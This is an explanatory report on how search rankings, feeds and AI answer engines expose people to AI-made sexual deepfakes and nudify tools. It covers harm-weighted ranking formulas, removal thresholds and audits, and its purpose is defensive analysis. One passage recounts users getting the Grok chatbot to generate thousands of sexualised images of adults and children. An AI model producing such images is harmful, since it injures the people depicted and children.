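# How Search, Recommendation and AI Answers Surface AI-Generated Abuse Material

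## How abuse material reaches people through search, feeds and AI answers

Search engines, app stores, social feeds and chatbots with web access all pick a few items from an enormous stock of material to show each person. That material includes sexual images made with AI from photographs of real people who never agreed to it, and software for making more. People also share such images directly, in group chats and at school, but what a stranger finds depends largely on how search engines and feeds rank items.

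Search companies now place an answer written by a language model above the list of links, or in its place. To judge whether this AI-powered search inherits, worsens or reduces the failures of ordinary search, we need to know what abuse material is, how it gets onto a results page, and what it would mean for a system to promote it.

### The material and the tools

Synthetic abuse material means sexual images or video, made or altered with AI, that show a real person without consent or that show a child. Researchers often use the term "AI-generated non-consensual intimate images". *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses that term both for the images and for the acts of making them, spreading them, or threatening to do either to extort money. The paper avoids "deepfake pornography" because activists object that "pornography" wrongly implies consent.

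The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, bans AI systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The word "realistic" makes the ban narrower than the definition above, which includes crude fakes because images that are obviously fake can also do harm. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, point out that many tools stamp their output as fake, and that the people depicted still suffer damage to their health, reputation and relationships. They cite a study of public attitudes in which labelling a pornographic deepfake as fictional did not make people think it less wrong.

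Consent is irrelevant to whether a sexualised image of a child is abuse material. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) classes every sexualised image of a child made or altered with AI as child sexual abuse material, even where no real child is identifiable. Ding and Suresh explain that law enforcement bodies hold databases of known illegal images of children, and software can compare new files against them. Such a database is harder to build for adults, because you cannot tell from a picture whether its subject agreed to it.

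A nudify tool is an app or website that turns a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. Ding and Suresh put the number of such services at around 200, all usable within minutes by someone with no technical skill. Most cases are clear, but general-purpose systems are harder to classify. Ding and colleagues recount that in late December 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot that the company xAI runs on the social network X, got it to produce thousands of sexualised images of adults and children. The EU's response is to ban systems intended to produce such images, as well as systems where such images are a foreseeable and easily reproducible result and the provider has not built adequate safeguards. Disguise also makes some tools hard to identify. Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*, reported on a network of more than 400 apps and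 websites that posed as harmless tools and revealed a deepfake function only after installation.

Any count of nudify tools therefore depends on how the counter defines them. An earlier 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, cited by Ding and colleagues, found 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with 705 million downloads between them. The group's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) found that its test accounts for a 13-year-old boy could access 135 in October, with 5.5 billion downloads. These totals presumably include many people who wanted an ordinary photo or video editor. They show how widely the capability has spread but give little indication of how often people use it.

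At least 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year, according to UNICEF. In some of the countries, that is 1 child in 25. UNICEF, the children's rights network ECPAT and INTERPOL drew on nationally representative household surveys, each covering children aged 12 to 17 and a parent or caregiver. The estimate misses children who never learned of the images or were unwilling to tell an interviewer. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute examined nearly 35,000 deepfake models that anyone could download from a single platform and found that 96% targeted identifiable women, according to ASIS International, a professional association for security managers.

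A ranking system can bring up the images, the tools, or pages that list and advertise the tools. In 2025, 47 American state attorneys general complained to Google, Yahoo and Microsoft about all three, in a letter that Ding and colleagues quote. Each needs a different remedy. A company can catch copies of a known image by hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints, but a nudify tool makes a new picture every time, with no existing fingerprint to match. An app store can remove a tool, but the Tech Transparency Project found that removed apps kept working on its test phones. A page that ranks "the best apps" may contain no nudity or AI, so a filter that looks for explicit pictures would treat it like any other software review.

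### Crawling, indexing and ranking

Google, in its guide to how its search engine works, describes three stages and adds that not every page gets through all of them.

Google's crawler, Googlebot, finds pages by following links from pages it has already found and reading lists that site owners submit. It then downloads text, images and video. Site owners can forbid it from crawling their pages, and it cannot reach pages behind a login. A search engine therefore cannot crawl a closed chat group whose members swap abuse images, but it can find a public page advertising the group.

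During indexing, Google analyses each page its crawler has fetched, including the title, text, image descriptions, images and videos. It may then store the result in a large database called the index. Google groups pages with similar content, picks one to represent the group, and keeps the others as alternates that it may show in other circumstances, such as when someone searches on a phone. Blocking one address therefore may not remove the copies. Google does not guarantee that it will index a page, and it names low quality as a common reason for leaving one out.

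Google ranks pages when somebody enters a query, a stage it calls serving. Its software searches the index for matching pages and returns those it scores as most relevant and highest in quality, based on hundreds of factors such as the searcher's language, location and device. Google does not accept payment for a higher place in these results and sells advertisements separately.

Services can act against abuse material at different stages. Delisting removes a page, an image or a whole site from the results. Demotion leaves it findable but moves it down the results, which reduces its exposure, the attention it is likely to get. How far a harmful page should drop depends on how the scoring formula weighs relevance against harm.

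### How feeds and AI answers differ from a results page

*Lecture II* (Lazar, 2024), a philosophical account of how platforms distribute attention, describes a recommender system as filtering all possible posts down to a shortlist for one user and then ranking the shortlist. The system uses what the platform knows or infers about the user instead of a search query. That information includes the user's past behaviour, which earlier recommendations have already shaped. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a feedback loop. Someone who engages with one sexualised clip may get more of them without asking for any.

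An AI answer engine is a search product in which a language model writes an answer from pages it has retrieved. Google tells site owners that its own versions, AI Overview and AI Mode, use its core ranking systems to retrieve pages from the ordinary search index, and that a page must be in that index to appear. This implies that delisting a page also removes it from AI answers, and that a page Google fails to delist remains available to them.

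AI answers still differ from results pages. The model runs additional searches of its own, which Google calls query fan-out. In Google's example, a question about a weedy lawn leads to a search for the best herbicides. A vague question about deepfakes could similarly lead to a more specific search that the user never typed. The answer is also written in prose, so the model can leave out a tool or add a warning, which a list of links rarely does. It can also name a tool in a confident sentence without linking to it, and the name could come from its training data rather than a retrieved page, since Google's models learn from publicly accessible web pages. Google's description may not apply to other companies' systems.

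### Amplification needs a baseline

Amplifying material means giving it more exposure than it would get under some baseline, so the common accusation that platforms amplify abuse has no definite meaning until someone states the baseline. Lazar's candidates include how many people see the average post, how many would have seen the post if the platform had made different choices, and how many would have seen it with no platform intervention. He doubts that the last one makes sense. He notes that a village noticeboard amplifies every notice on it compared with having no board, and calls this passive amplification. In active amplification, a platform distributes particular items to particular people, which on his account includes answering search queries as well as recommending posts.

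An invented case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a search engine's index holds 1,000 pages that match a local councillor's name, and 20 of them carry synthetic abuse material. One of the first ten results for her name is abusive today, down from four a year ago, before the company changed its ranking.

| Baseline | Abusive results in first ten under the baseline | Today | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
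| Present in the index, listed nowhere | 0 | 1 | Amplified, like every other result shown |
| Unranked list, random order | 0.2 on average | 1 | Amplified fivefold |
| Unranked list, newest first | 3, if spammers posted heavily this week | 1 | Reduced by two thirds |
| Earlier version of the ranking | 4 | 1 | Reduced by three quarters |

All four verdicts are correct. Compared with simply being in the index, any page the engine lists is amplified, so this baseline shows that the engine plays a part but cannot distinguish good ranking from bad. Comparing the results with a random list of matching pages shows whether the ranking favours abuse over the other matches. A company reporting progress will naturally compare its system with an earlier version. Google made this kind of comparison when it said its updates had cut exposure to explicit images by over 70% on searches that pair a personal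 name with a request for such material, a figure relayed by the British online-safety charity SWGfL. Such a figure looks better when the starting point was worse, and it does not show how much exposure remains.

A count of abusive results also doesn't show where they rank. If the councillor's results had four abusive pages at the bottom last year and have one in first place now, the abuse may be getting about as much attention as before.

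Social media researchers have studied the same problem with political content rather than sexual abuse material. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) has the strongest design. It compared ordinary users with a randomly chosen group of nearly two million daily active accounts that Twitter had kept on an unpersonalised, newest-first feed. Only a platform can run that experiment. Morosini and colleagues worked from outside the platform, using 1,120 X accounts operated by AI agents, each of which played a fixed persona and browsed both the ranked and chronological feeds. The ranked feed amplified toxic and right-leaning content overall, but the amounts varied sharply with the user's ideology, and it suppressed left-leaning posts for right-leaning users. Any claim of amplification should therefore also specify which users it applies to.

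*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) uses a different baseline, the timelines of politically balanced accounts. If an author appears five times per 1,000 posts in left-leaning timelines and twice in balanced ones, the formula adds one to each figure, divides the first by the second, and subtracts one, which gives 6/3 − 1, or 100% amplification. This means left-leaning users see the author more often than balanced users do, but the platform could still be pushing the author's posts down for everybody.

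A newest-first feed favors accounts that post often, so it is not a neutral baseline. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed in which an account's visibility is proportional to how much it posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) measures amplification by subtracting an author's posts in the chronological timeline from those in the ranked one, and acknowledges that the chronological timeline is open to spam. This matters for nudify tools, whose sellers appear to flood the channels they use. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online* attributes a major spike in online mentions of such tools in mid-2023 to suspected automated advertising. Almost any ranking would look responsible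 compared with a chronological feed full of such advertising.

### Seekers, name searches and unasked encounters

Searches for abuse material, or for a tool to make it, are the hardest case for a ranking system because the harmful page is the one that best fits the request. ISD found at least one nudify tool within the first 20 results on Google, Yahoo and Bing for common search terms. A determined person would probably find one anyway, through a forum or a friend, but that is much less obvious for a curious teenager. The Tech Transparency Project's test accounts for a 13-year-old could download dozens of these apps whether or not parental controls were on. The system's responsibility here is for making an intended harm easy, and it is greater the more searchers would give up if the first page of results did not help them.

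A person who searches for a named individual usually has an ordinary purpose, such as checking a job applicant, looking up a teacher or, for a victim, finding out what other people see. Abuse material serves none of these purposes, so the conflict between relevance and harm mostly disappears, and showing the material is bad ranking. It also harms the person named, who has no say in the search. The Business Standard's *Deepfake clickbait tops Google search results for harassment victims* reports that the fact-checking group Dismislab found spam pages made up more than half of the results for one victim's name on 21 July. Attackers had planted the pages on university, government and company websites. According to the report, Google's ranking gives extra weight to .edu and .gov domains, which lifted the links onto the first page. Most of the links held no explicit material and sent visitors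 to pornography or betting sites, but the results still advertised a deepfake beside the victim's name.

Some people look for explicit material of a particular person by adding a sexual term to that person's name. According to SWGfL, Google's policy is to aim to show non-explicit pages, such as news articles, for these searches. Google puts protecting the person named ahead of giving searchers what they asked for.

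Some people are shown the material without asking for it. The platform chooses both the item and the viewer, sometimes because an advertiser paid it to, so it cannot share the blame with a user who requested the material. According to Ding and colleagues, journalists at 404 Media and Indicator have documented thousands of advertisements for nudify tools on Instagram. It is harder to say how many people encounter the material this way. Internet Matters, a British online-safety organisation, reported that 13% of children had encountered a nude deepfake, but the figure does not separate pictures sent by classmates from those shown in feeds. Whether material is unasked for is also a matter of degree, since feeds respond to what their users have done before. AI answers can also show people tools they did not ask for, such as when a worried parent asks how sexual deepfakes work and is given the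 name of a tool.

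## How a ranking objective weighs relevance against harm

A search engine or feed scores items with a formula called its ranking objective, which determines whether a nudify tool appears first, tenth or not at all. Companies seldom publish their formulas in full, but the published theory is simple enough to work through by hand.

### Ranking by probability of relevance

The classical rule for search, the probability ranking principle, is to list documents in order of how likely each is to be relevant to the searcher. *Probabilistic Retrieval*, a chapter of van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook, gives the standard wording, in which this order is the most effective possible for the user, given the data the system has. If a page with a 40% chance of being relevant sits above one with a 70% chance, swapping them makes the searcher more likely to find something useful early, and repeating such swaps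 eventually puts the whole list in the principle's order.

*The 1/0 loss case*, a section of Manning, Raghavan and Schütze's textbook on information retrieval, gives the formal result. If a system loses a point for every irrelevant page it returns and every relevant page it misses, ranking by probability of relevance minimises its expected loss. This assumes the probabilities are exactly right, which in practice they never are.

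Suppose someone searches for a tool that makes fake nudes, and the index holds three matching pages. A working tool has a 0.9 probability of being relevant to this searcher, a news article about such tools 0.6, and a page of help for victims 0.5. (The figures need not add up to one, because a searcher can find several pages relevant.) The principle puts the tool first because its formula includes only relevance to the searcher, and nothing about the woman whose photograph will go into the tool.

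In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2023) argues that child abuse material is relevant to the people who search for it, so a search engine that refuses to return it lets another value, the protection of children, override relevance. Phillips-Brown considers this presumably good.

Textbook versions of the principle include costs, but only the searcher's. In *The PRP with retrieval costs* (2008), from the same textbook, C₀ is the cost of showing an irrelevant page and C₁ is the cost of missing a relevant one. The system calculates C₀(1 − p) − C₁p for each page, where p is the probability that the page is relevant, and next shows the page with the lowest result. That expression equals C₀ − (C₀ + C₁)p, which falls as p rises, so the order doesn't change and the tool stays first. Because these costs are the same for every page, they affect only where the list stops, and harm can change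 the order only if its cost differs between pages.

Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, found that the principle holds only under certain assumptions, mainly because it considers each document separately from the rest. A searcher who already has one working tool gains little from a second. A second tool probably also adds little harm, since one is enough to make an image. Removing four of five tools from a results page may therefore prevent much less than four fifths of the harm. The scores below share this weakness because they also treat each page separately.

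### Ranking by predicted engagement

Viewers usually don't enter a query in a feed, so most feeds rank items by what the viewer is likely to do. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, describes the core of a typical ranking algorithm as a weighted sum of predictions, such as the probability that the user will click on an item and the probability that they will share it. Full systems often add hundreds of further terms.

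People don't always want the content they are predicted to engage with. Someone may stare at a fake nude of a classmate out of shock, and a system that rewards viewing time will count those seconds in favor of showing more. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it nears the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. Many of the workshop's participants reported that items with high predicted engagement tended to score worse on quality, though Cunningham and colleagues warn that this is hard to measure from the items a platform chose to show.

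Platforms already correct for some of this with quality scores, which rate an item the same way for every viewer. Cunningham and colleagues list toxicity, spam and nudity scores as examples. Adding a harm term would therefore not require a new kind of score. A nudity score is a poor substitute for a harm term because it would rate a consensual nude photograph and a deepfake alike.

The commercial cost may also be smaller than it first appears. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered and rose within three months. YouTube reported this result itself, and it concerns tabloid videos, so it is only weak evidence about sexual material.

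### Subtracting a penalty for harm

The simplest way to bring in the person in the photograph is to subtract a penalty:

score = relevance − λ × harm

Harm runs from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) is a weight the company chooses. It works as an exchange rate, fixing how much relevance the company will give up to avoid one unit of harm. Setting the tool's harm at 1 and the other two pages' at 0 gives these scores:

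| Page | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.35 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudify tool (relevance 0.9, harm 1) | 0.9, first | 0.7, first | 0.55, second | 0.4, third |
| News article (relevance 0.6, harm 0) | 0.6, second | 0.6, second | 0.6, first | 0.6, first |
| Victim-help page (relevance 0.5, harm 0) | 0.5, third | 0.5, third | 0.5, third | 0.5, second |

The tool falls to second place when λ passes 0.3, its lead in relevance over the article, and to third when λ passes 0.4, its lead over the help page.

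Pages of intermediate harm are harder to handle. Suppose the index also holds a list of "the best apps" with relevance 0.8. Its harm is 0.5 because it generates no material itself but links directly to tools that do. At λ = 0.35 it scores 0.625 and ranks first, above the article. A company that tuned λ by checking only where the tools themselves ranked would conclude that it had solved the problem, even though the top result was a directory of tools.

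The penalty makes results less relevant for some queries but not others. Phillips-Brown distinguishes cases where another value *overrides* relevance, by pushing a more relevant page below a less relevant one, from cases where it *supplements* relevance, by choosing between pages that relevance alone cannot order. Relevance has several dimensions, including how informative a page is and how salient its subject is, and there is often no correct way to weigh them against each other. A guide to the law and a tour of the software might serve a parent's vague question about deepfakes equally well. Even a tiny λ then puts the guide first, and the parent's results are no less relevant. Moving a tool down for someone who searched for one does override relevance, and needs a justification.

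Research on harm-aware ranking has concentrated on other subjects, mainly false health information. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on shared collections, ran a track on it. According to *DS4DH at TREC Health Misinformation 2021* (2022), a system's score was its match with an ideal list of helpful pages minus its match with a list of harmful ones, which is equivalent to setting λ to 1. One system scored 0.136 for helpful pages and 0.095 for harmful ones, a difference of 0.041. Another scored 0.006 for helpful pages and ended with a difference of −0.016. It had found almost nothing of either kind, so a measure of harm alone would have made it look better than it was.

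A penalty can also be applied to a list that another system has already ranked. *University of Copenhagen Participation in TREC Health Misinformation Track 2020* (2021) re-sorted the top 200 documents for each query by a misinformation score, which moved harmful documents towards the end. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) does something similar for social media posts. A language model compares posts in pairs and raises the harm score of the more harmful one. If it judges both harmless, neither score rises, so harmless posts don't drop in the ranking just because they were compared with each other. Both methods re-sort by harm alone, so relevance matters only in choosing the initial list.

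A harm penalty in a ranking objective can have no effect on what gets recommended. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) modelled a platform that never recommends harmful items, although its users can still find them elsewhere. Suppose a user accepts a recommendation with probability c, and otherwise picks something from the wider internet, where a share s of what appeals to that user is harmful. The probability of harm is then (1 − c)s. Clicks minus λ times harm is c − λ(1 − c)s, which equals c(1 + λs) − λs. If s is fixed, this is largest when c is largest, however large λ is. A company could therefore truthfully say that its objective includes harm while making the same recommendations as if it maximised clicks alone.

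The result changes when a user's tastes drift towards whatever they last chose, because recommendations then affect s. By the same logic, a feed that removed every deepfake but promoted sexualised clips could still lead some users towards deepfakes. Chee and colleagues tested methods that account for drift on film-rating data, using parental guidance ratings to identify harmful films. These methods were up to 77% better than simpler ones at combining clicks with low harm. Nobody appears to have run such a test on synthetic abuse material.

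*First, do no harm* (2026), a paper on self-harm content, addresses the same difficulty by varying the penalty with the user's vulnerability. This approach only partly applies to abuse material. A larger λ for a child's account would protect the child, but a deepfake hurts the person it depicts just as much regardless of how vulnerable the viewer is.

### Counting harmful results and measuring exposure

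Moving the tool from first place to third helps only as much as attention falls between those places. Researchers commonly estimate this with a discount, and *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021), a survey, gives the usual one:

exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

First place gets 1, second 0.63, third 0.5 and tenth 0.29. Pushing the tool down to third therefore halves its exposure.

Adding up the exposure of every harmful result gives a total for the page, which can rank pages differently from a simple count. Two harmful results at ranks 1 and 2 add up to 1.63, while four at ranks 7 to 10 add up to 1.24. The second page has twice as many harmful results but about a quarter less exposure. For the invented councillor, replacing four abusive results at the bottom of the page with one at the top would cut the count by 75% but exposure by only 19%, from 1.24 to 1.

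The discount is a convention and probably gives low positions too much weight. It gives rank 100 an exposure of 0.15, about a seventh of what first place gets, whereas search marketers joke that hardly anyone looks at the second page of Google. If attention instead fell in proportion to 1/rank, the top two results would total 1.5 and the bottom four 0.48. Both formulas lead to the same conclusion here, but the gap is much wider with 1/rank, so an auditor should state which formula was used.

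Small differences in score can also become large differences in exposure. At λ = 0.29, the tool scores 0.61 and the article 0.60, but the tool gets 58% more exposure because it ranks first. A company could reverse their order by raising λ to 0.31.

AI answers fit this measure badly, because no agreed discount covers three pages cited in one paragraph or a tool named without a link.

### When to remove a page

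So far the harm scores have been certain. In practice a classifier, a program trained to sort items into categories, supplies only a probability p that a page contains synthetic abuse material. Let B be the value lost when a company wrongly removes a legitimate page, and H the harm done when it wrongly includes an abusive one. Keeping the page has an expected cost of pH, because it does harm only if it is abusive. Removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, because removal is a mistake only if the page is legitimate. Removal is cheaper when

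pH > (1 − p)B, which rearranges to p > B / (B + H).

If H is nine times B, the threshold is 1/10, so the company should remove any page with more than a 10% chance of being abusive. Among ten pages that each have exactly a 10% chance, on average one is abusive and nine are legitimate. Removing all ten prevents 9B of harm and loses 9B of value, so removing them is no better or worse than keeping them.

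The general rule behind this, from Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is to choose the decision with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives the threshold from that rule. The threshold is 0.5 when the costs are equal and 0.01 when H is 99 times B. If 1,000 pages each have a 20% chance of being abusive, a threshold of 0.01 removes all of them, about 800 wrongly. Anyone who objects to that outcome must either argue that H is less than four times B or find a better classifier.

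*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) applies the same threshold to content moderation and adds a third option, sending the item to a person at a fixed loss. With B at 1, H at 9 and a review loss of 0.3, leaving a page up has the lowest expected loss when p is below about 0.03, and removing it has the lowest when p is above 0.7. Pages in between go to a reviewer. Without reviewers, pages with p between 0.1 and 0.7 would be removed automatically. The review option is useful as long as its loss is below 0.9, the expected loss at the threshold.

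If moving a page down the results reduces its expected value and expected harm in the same proportion, a page whose expected harm exceeds its expected value in first place is still net harmful in fortieth. Demotion would then reduce the net harm without eliminating it, so the company should remove the page. Demotion makes sense when harm falls faster than value as a page sinks. That could be true of nudify tools, where a curious teenager gives up after a few results and an investigator looking for a particular site keeps scrolling. Demotion also makes sense when removal would do damage that demotion would not, such as leaving a site's lawful customers unable to find it even by name.

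### Penalties, constraints and whole classes of query

Even with a penalty, a harmful page can still rank first if it is relevant enough. Suppose a query is phrased obscurely and the best harmless page has a relevance of only 0.3. At λ = 0.5 the tool scores 0.4 and is first again, although the same λ put it third on the earlier query. A fixed penalty therefore fails on the queries where harmless alternatives are least relevant.

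A hard constraint limits harm regardless of relevance. A company might bar any page whose harm exceeds some level, or cap the total harmful exposure on a page of results. Under the formula above, a cap of 0.3 would allow one harmful result in tenth place and none higher. When few harmless results exist, the page of results will be shorter or less relevant.

Coupette, Neumann and Gionis (2023), in *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring*, put the constraint on relevance instead. They modeled a recommendation system as a network in which each video links to the videos recommended beside it, and gave each video a harm score between 0 and 1. A simulated user follows links at random, with a fixed chance of leaving after each video. Exposure is the total harm the user is expected to encounter before leaving, so it covers a whole session, whereas the earlier formula covered one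 list. Their method, Gamine, replaces recommendations one at a time, choosing the swap that reduces exposure most while keeping every list's relevance above a floor. On YouTube networks with several hundred thousand links, 100 swaps halved exposure, and no list lost more than 5% of its relevance.

That ratio is encouraging, but random clicking doesn't represent deliberate searching well. It is also easier to substitute other content in recommendations, because a viewer may be just as happy with a different video, while someone looking for a nudify tool won't accept a news article instead.

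*You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) sets a limit directly on the rate of unwanted items. The operator picks an acceptable rate, and the system uses past data to work out how strict its filter must be to stay within that rate on average. It replaces filtered videos with ones the user has already watched for long enough and never reported, so the page doesn't run short. The method is unsuitable for abuse material as it stands. The limit holds only on average, so some users see more unwanted items than it allows. The system also learns what is harmful from viewers' reports, so a deepfake that its viewers enjoy would count as harmless.

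Penalties and constraints are both applied to pages one at a time, which is a particular problem for adult material because a picture doesn't show whether the person in it consented. A company may do better to judge the query. Suppose that 2% of the explicit pages returned for general adult searches show someone without consent, against 80% for searches that pair an ordinary person's name with a sexual term. If a classifier cannot tell the pages apart, the probability that any page is nonconsensual is the rate for its type of search. With a removal threshold of 0.1, the company would keep all the explicit pages for general searches and remove all of them for searches that name an ordinary person.

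Google already changes the results page for a whole class of query, searches for child sexual abuse material. *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search* (Umbach, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) describes a notice that appears above the results when a classifier judges that someone is seeking such material. The notice appeared on about 20 million queries a month between August 2024 and January 2025. In February 2025, Google changed the wording in 11 regions from a message mainly about reporting illegal content to one about the consequences of seeking it and where to get help. The new wording reduced further searches for such material in the same session by 3.8 percentage points compared with the old wording. About 0.73% of viewers clicked through to a help service.

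The 3.8 points measure the gain from better wording, not the notice's overall effect. They also don't account for people who carried on elsewhere. Umbach and colleagues report that on a pornography site that showed warnings, 82% of the users warned did not search for such material again in that session. Some of them would presumably have stopped anyway.

A query rule can also handle a high volume of searches, because an operator can block a search without assessing any pages. Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* records more than 3 million blocked searches for child abuse material on one dark web search engine over 140 days in 2025, around 16% of all searches there.

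There is much less evidence on sexual deepfakes of adults. *Think Twice Before You Search* (Rao and Thakur, 2025) describes searches for non-consensual intimate images as an under-studied route to sharing and making them, and examines warning messages as a response. According to Ding and colleagues, the letter from 47 state attorneys general also asked for warnings, and for policies that steer users away from such content.

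When AI search uses query fan-out, a rule that checks only the user's words could allow a vague question and miss the more specific search that the model sends next. The company would need to apply its rule to both the question and the search.

### Objections

Lawful adult material is the hardest to protect under these rules. The law professor James Grimmelmann, whom Phillips-Brown quotes, argues that helping people find what they want is a great social good and that telling them what they should see intrudes on their autonomy. A company that penalised all nudity would demote the work of consenting performers, and a steep drop in ranking can ruin a business. Foundem, a British price-comparison site, fell from Google's top three results to the 70s in June 2006 and never recovered its traffic. Its case led to a €2.42 billion European fine against Google for favouring its own shopping service.

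Grimmelmann's example, however, is a reader who wants to see antisemitic pages, and the autonomy at stake is the reader's own. Someone using a nudify tool acts on another person's body and reputation, so the searcher's autonomy cannot settle whether a search engine should show the tool. The objection still gives a company good reason to define harm by consent and by what a tool does, and to rely on nudity as little as possible. It is also a reason not to apply a blanket rule to searches that pair a name with sexual terms. Such searches are ordinary for an adult performer, and the share of abusive results may be low enough to keep the pages in the results.

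Journalists write about nudify tools, and a crude classifier will confuse their articles with the tools. Umbach and colleagues acknowledge that people following a news story trigger Google's notice. A notice takes only a second of a news reader's attention, so B is tiny and even a very low threshold is defensible. Removing the results would keep the reader from the story, so removal needs a much higher threshold. Some articles are harmful, because a story that names and links to a tool can serve as a directory. An accurate scoring system would give such an article a harm score above 0, not the 0 used in the example above. The penalty would then favour reports that leave out the links.

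A victim who has heard that fakes of her exist will search for her own name, perhaps with the very terms that a query rule targets, to find the pages and ask for their removal. If a search engine hides them all, she may conclude that they are gone when they are still online. Experts who helped Google redesign its notice raised a version of this point. The new notice offers support for victims as well as help for people worried about their own behaviour, but it does not show her the pages. A private search that shows a verified person everything matching her own name or face would do so, but it would give the company more sensitive data. Most victims would presumably still want the material hidden from everyone else, so this problem is a better reason to add such a service than to leave the results alone.

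Everything above depends on a classifier's probabilities, which can be badly wrong. Yadav tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. When the model assigned a comment a 0.97 probability of being toxic, only 49% of raters on average had called it toxic. Statistical correction roughly halved the average error on ordinary traffic. A threshold of 0.1 means little when the true probability behind a score of 0.1 is unknown. These figures come from text comments judged for rudeness and will not transfer to images, but a company that has not checked its own classifier in this way has no grounds for trusting its threshold.

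Sending doubtful cases to reviewers helps only if the system can recognise those cases. Yadav found that the model's confidence was good at predicting which automatic decisions would be serious mistakes but useless for spotting comments on which people disagreed. A company therefore has to decide whether its reviewers should handle likely mistakes or contested comments. Neither choice covers disguised nudify tools like those in Apple's App Store. A classifier that reads only the store page will give them a low probability of harm, and the company will learn what they do only if someone installs them.

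## Keyword audits of search engines

Outsiders cannot see the scores a search engine gives to pages, but they can enter search terms and count the results. A keyword audit does this with general terms, such as the common names for sexual deepfakes or for the tools that make them. Journalists, charities and research groups have published several such audits since 2024. In each audit, abuse material or tools were easy to find on at least one search engine, but their results differ on which engine is worst.

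### Celebrity searches in early 2024

In January 2024, NBC News searched Google and Bing for 36 famous women, adding a word for deepfakes to each name and turning off safe search, the filter that hides explicit results. Deepfakes were among the top results for 34 of the women on Google and 35 on Bing, according to NBC Chicago, a local station. More than half of the top results led to one popular deepfake site or a competitor.

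Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, had reached a similar result in 2023 with 6,000 Google searches on 100 public figures, including elected officials, singers and chess players. According to Ding and colleagues, 99.69% of the searches that paired a name with a word for deepfakes returned a deepfake site on the first page.

Scores this close to 100% cannot show which engines are better. In NBC's test, Google and Bing differed by only one celebrity. NBC also recorded only whether a search returned any deepfake near the top, so a page with one scored the same as a page with ten. Its searches show what a determined person would find with the filter off, but they don't reliably show what someone looking for an actress's films would see.

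In a March 2024 column in The Salt Lake Tribune (2024), Nicholas Kristof reported that explicit videos of female celebrities took seven of the top ten video places on Google in one search, all ten on Bing and none on Yahoo. He argued from Yahoo's result that the problem is avoidable. However, Yahoo gets its search results from Bing, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. If that was already so in 2024, Yahoo's result could be due to a stricter filter or a separate source of videos, but not to a cleaner index.

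### One query, searched twice

*Mindre synligt, stadig søgbart* ("Less visible, still searchable"), published by the Danish group Digitalt Ansvar in 2025, gives the clearest before-and-after comparison. The group searched Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for one general term for sexual deepfakes on 1 February 2024 and again on 10 October 2025, classifying the first 100 results from each engine both times. Harmful results fell from 92 to 0 on Bing and from 65 to 0 on DuckDuckGo. On Google they rose from 26 to 33, but appeared lower on the list.

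The researchers counted a result as harmful if its description on the results page showed that the site held sexual deepfakes or offered tools for making them. They never had to open the sites, so they avoided viewing illegal material. They withheld the list of results so that nobody could use it as a directory.

Descriptions can hide abuse or advertise material that isn't there. Bing's zero means that no result advertised abuse, since a site that described itself as a harmless photo editor would not count. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found results still in the index after the content, or the whole site, had gone. Some descriptions were never true, such as those of spam pages that promised a deepfake of a harassment victim but led to betting sites.

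If search engines penalise explicit descriptions, site owners have a reason to write blander ones between audits, and some of the improvement in a second audit would then be relabelling. Relabelling cannot explain much of Bing's fall from 92, because Google still listed 33 plainly described results on the same day. Site closures cannot explain much of it either. The largest deepfake site shut down in May 2025, but seven of the ten dedicated sites in the 2024 results appeared again in 2025. The most likely cause is therefore a change at Bing.

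It is less clear what Microsoft changed. It may have delisted the sites or pushed them out of the first 100 results, and a count of those results would look the same either way. Searching for a site by name would show which happened, since only a demoted site should still appear.

DuckDuckGo's fall to zero probably reflects Bing's success. DuckDuckGo (2023) states that it takes most of its ordinary links and images from Bing, rarely reorders or delists links, and also uses its own crawler and indexes. The two engines' results were not identical in 2024, when Bing had 27 more harmful results. A difference in filter settings might explain the gap, but Digitalt Ansvar does not state the settings it used. If Microsoft removes a page from the results it supplies, the page will usually disappear from DuckDuckGo too, so the audit is better read as comparing two search engines than three.

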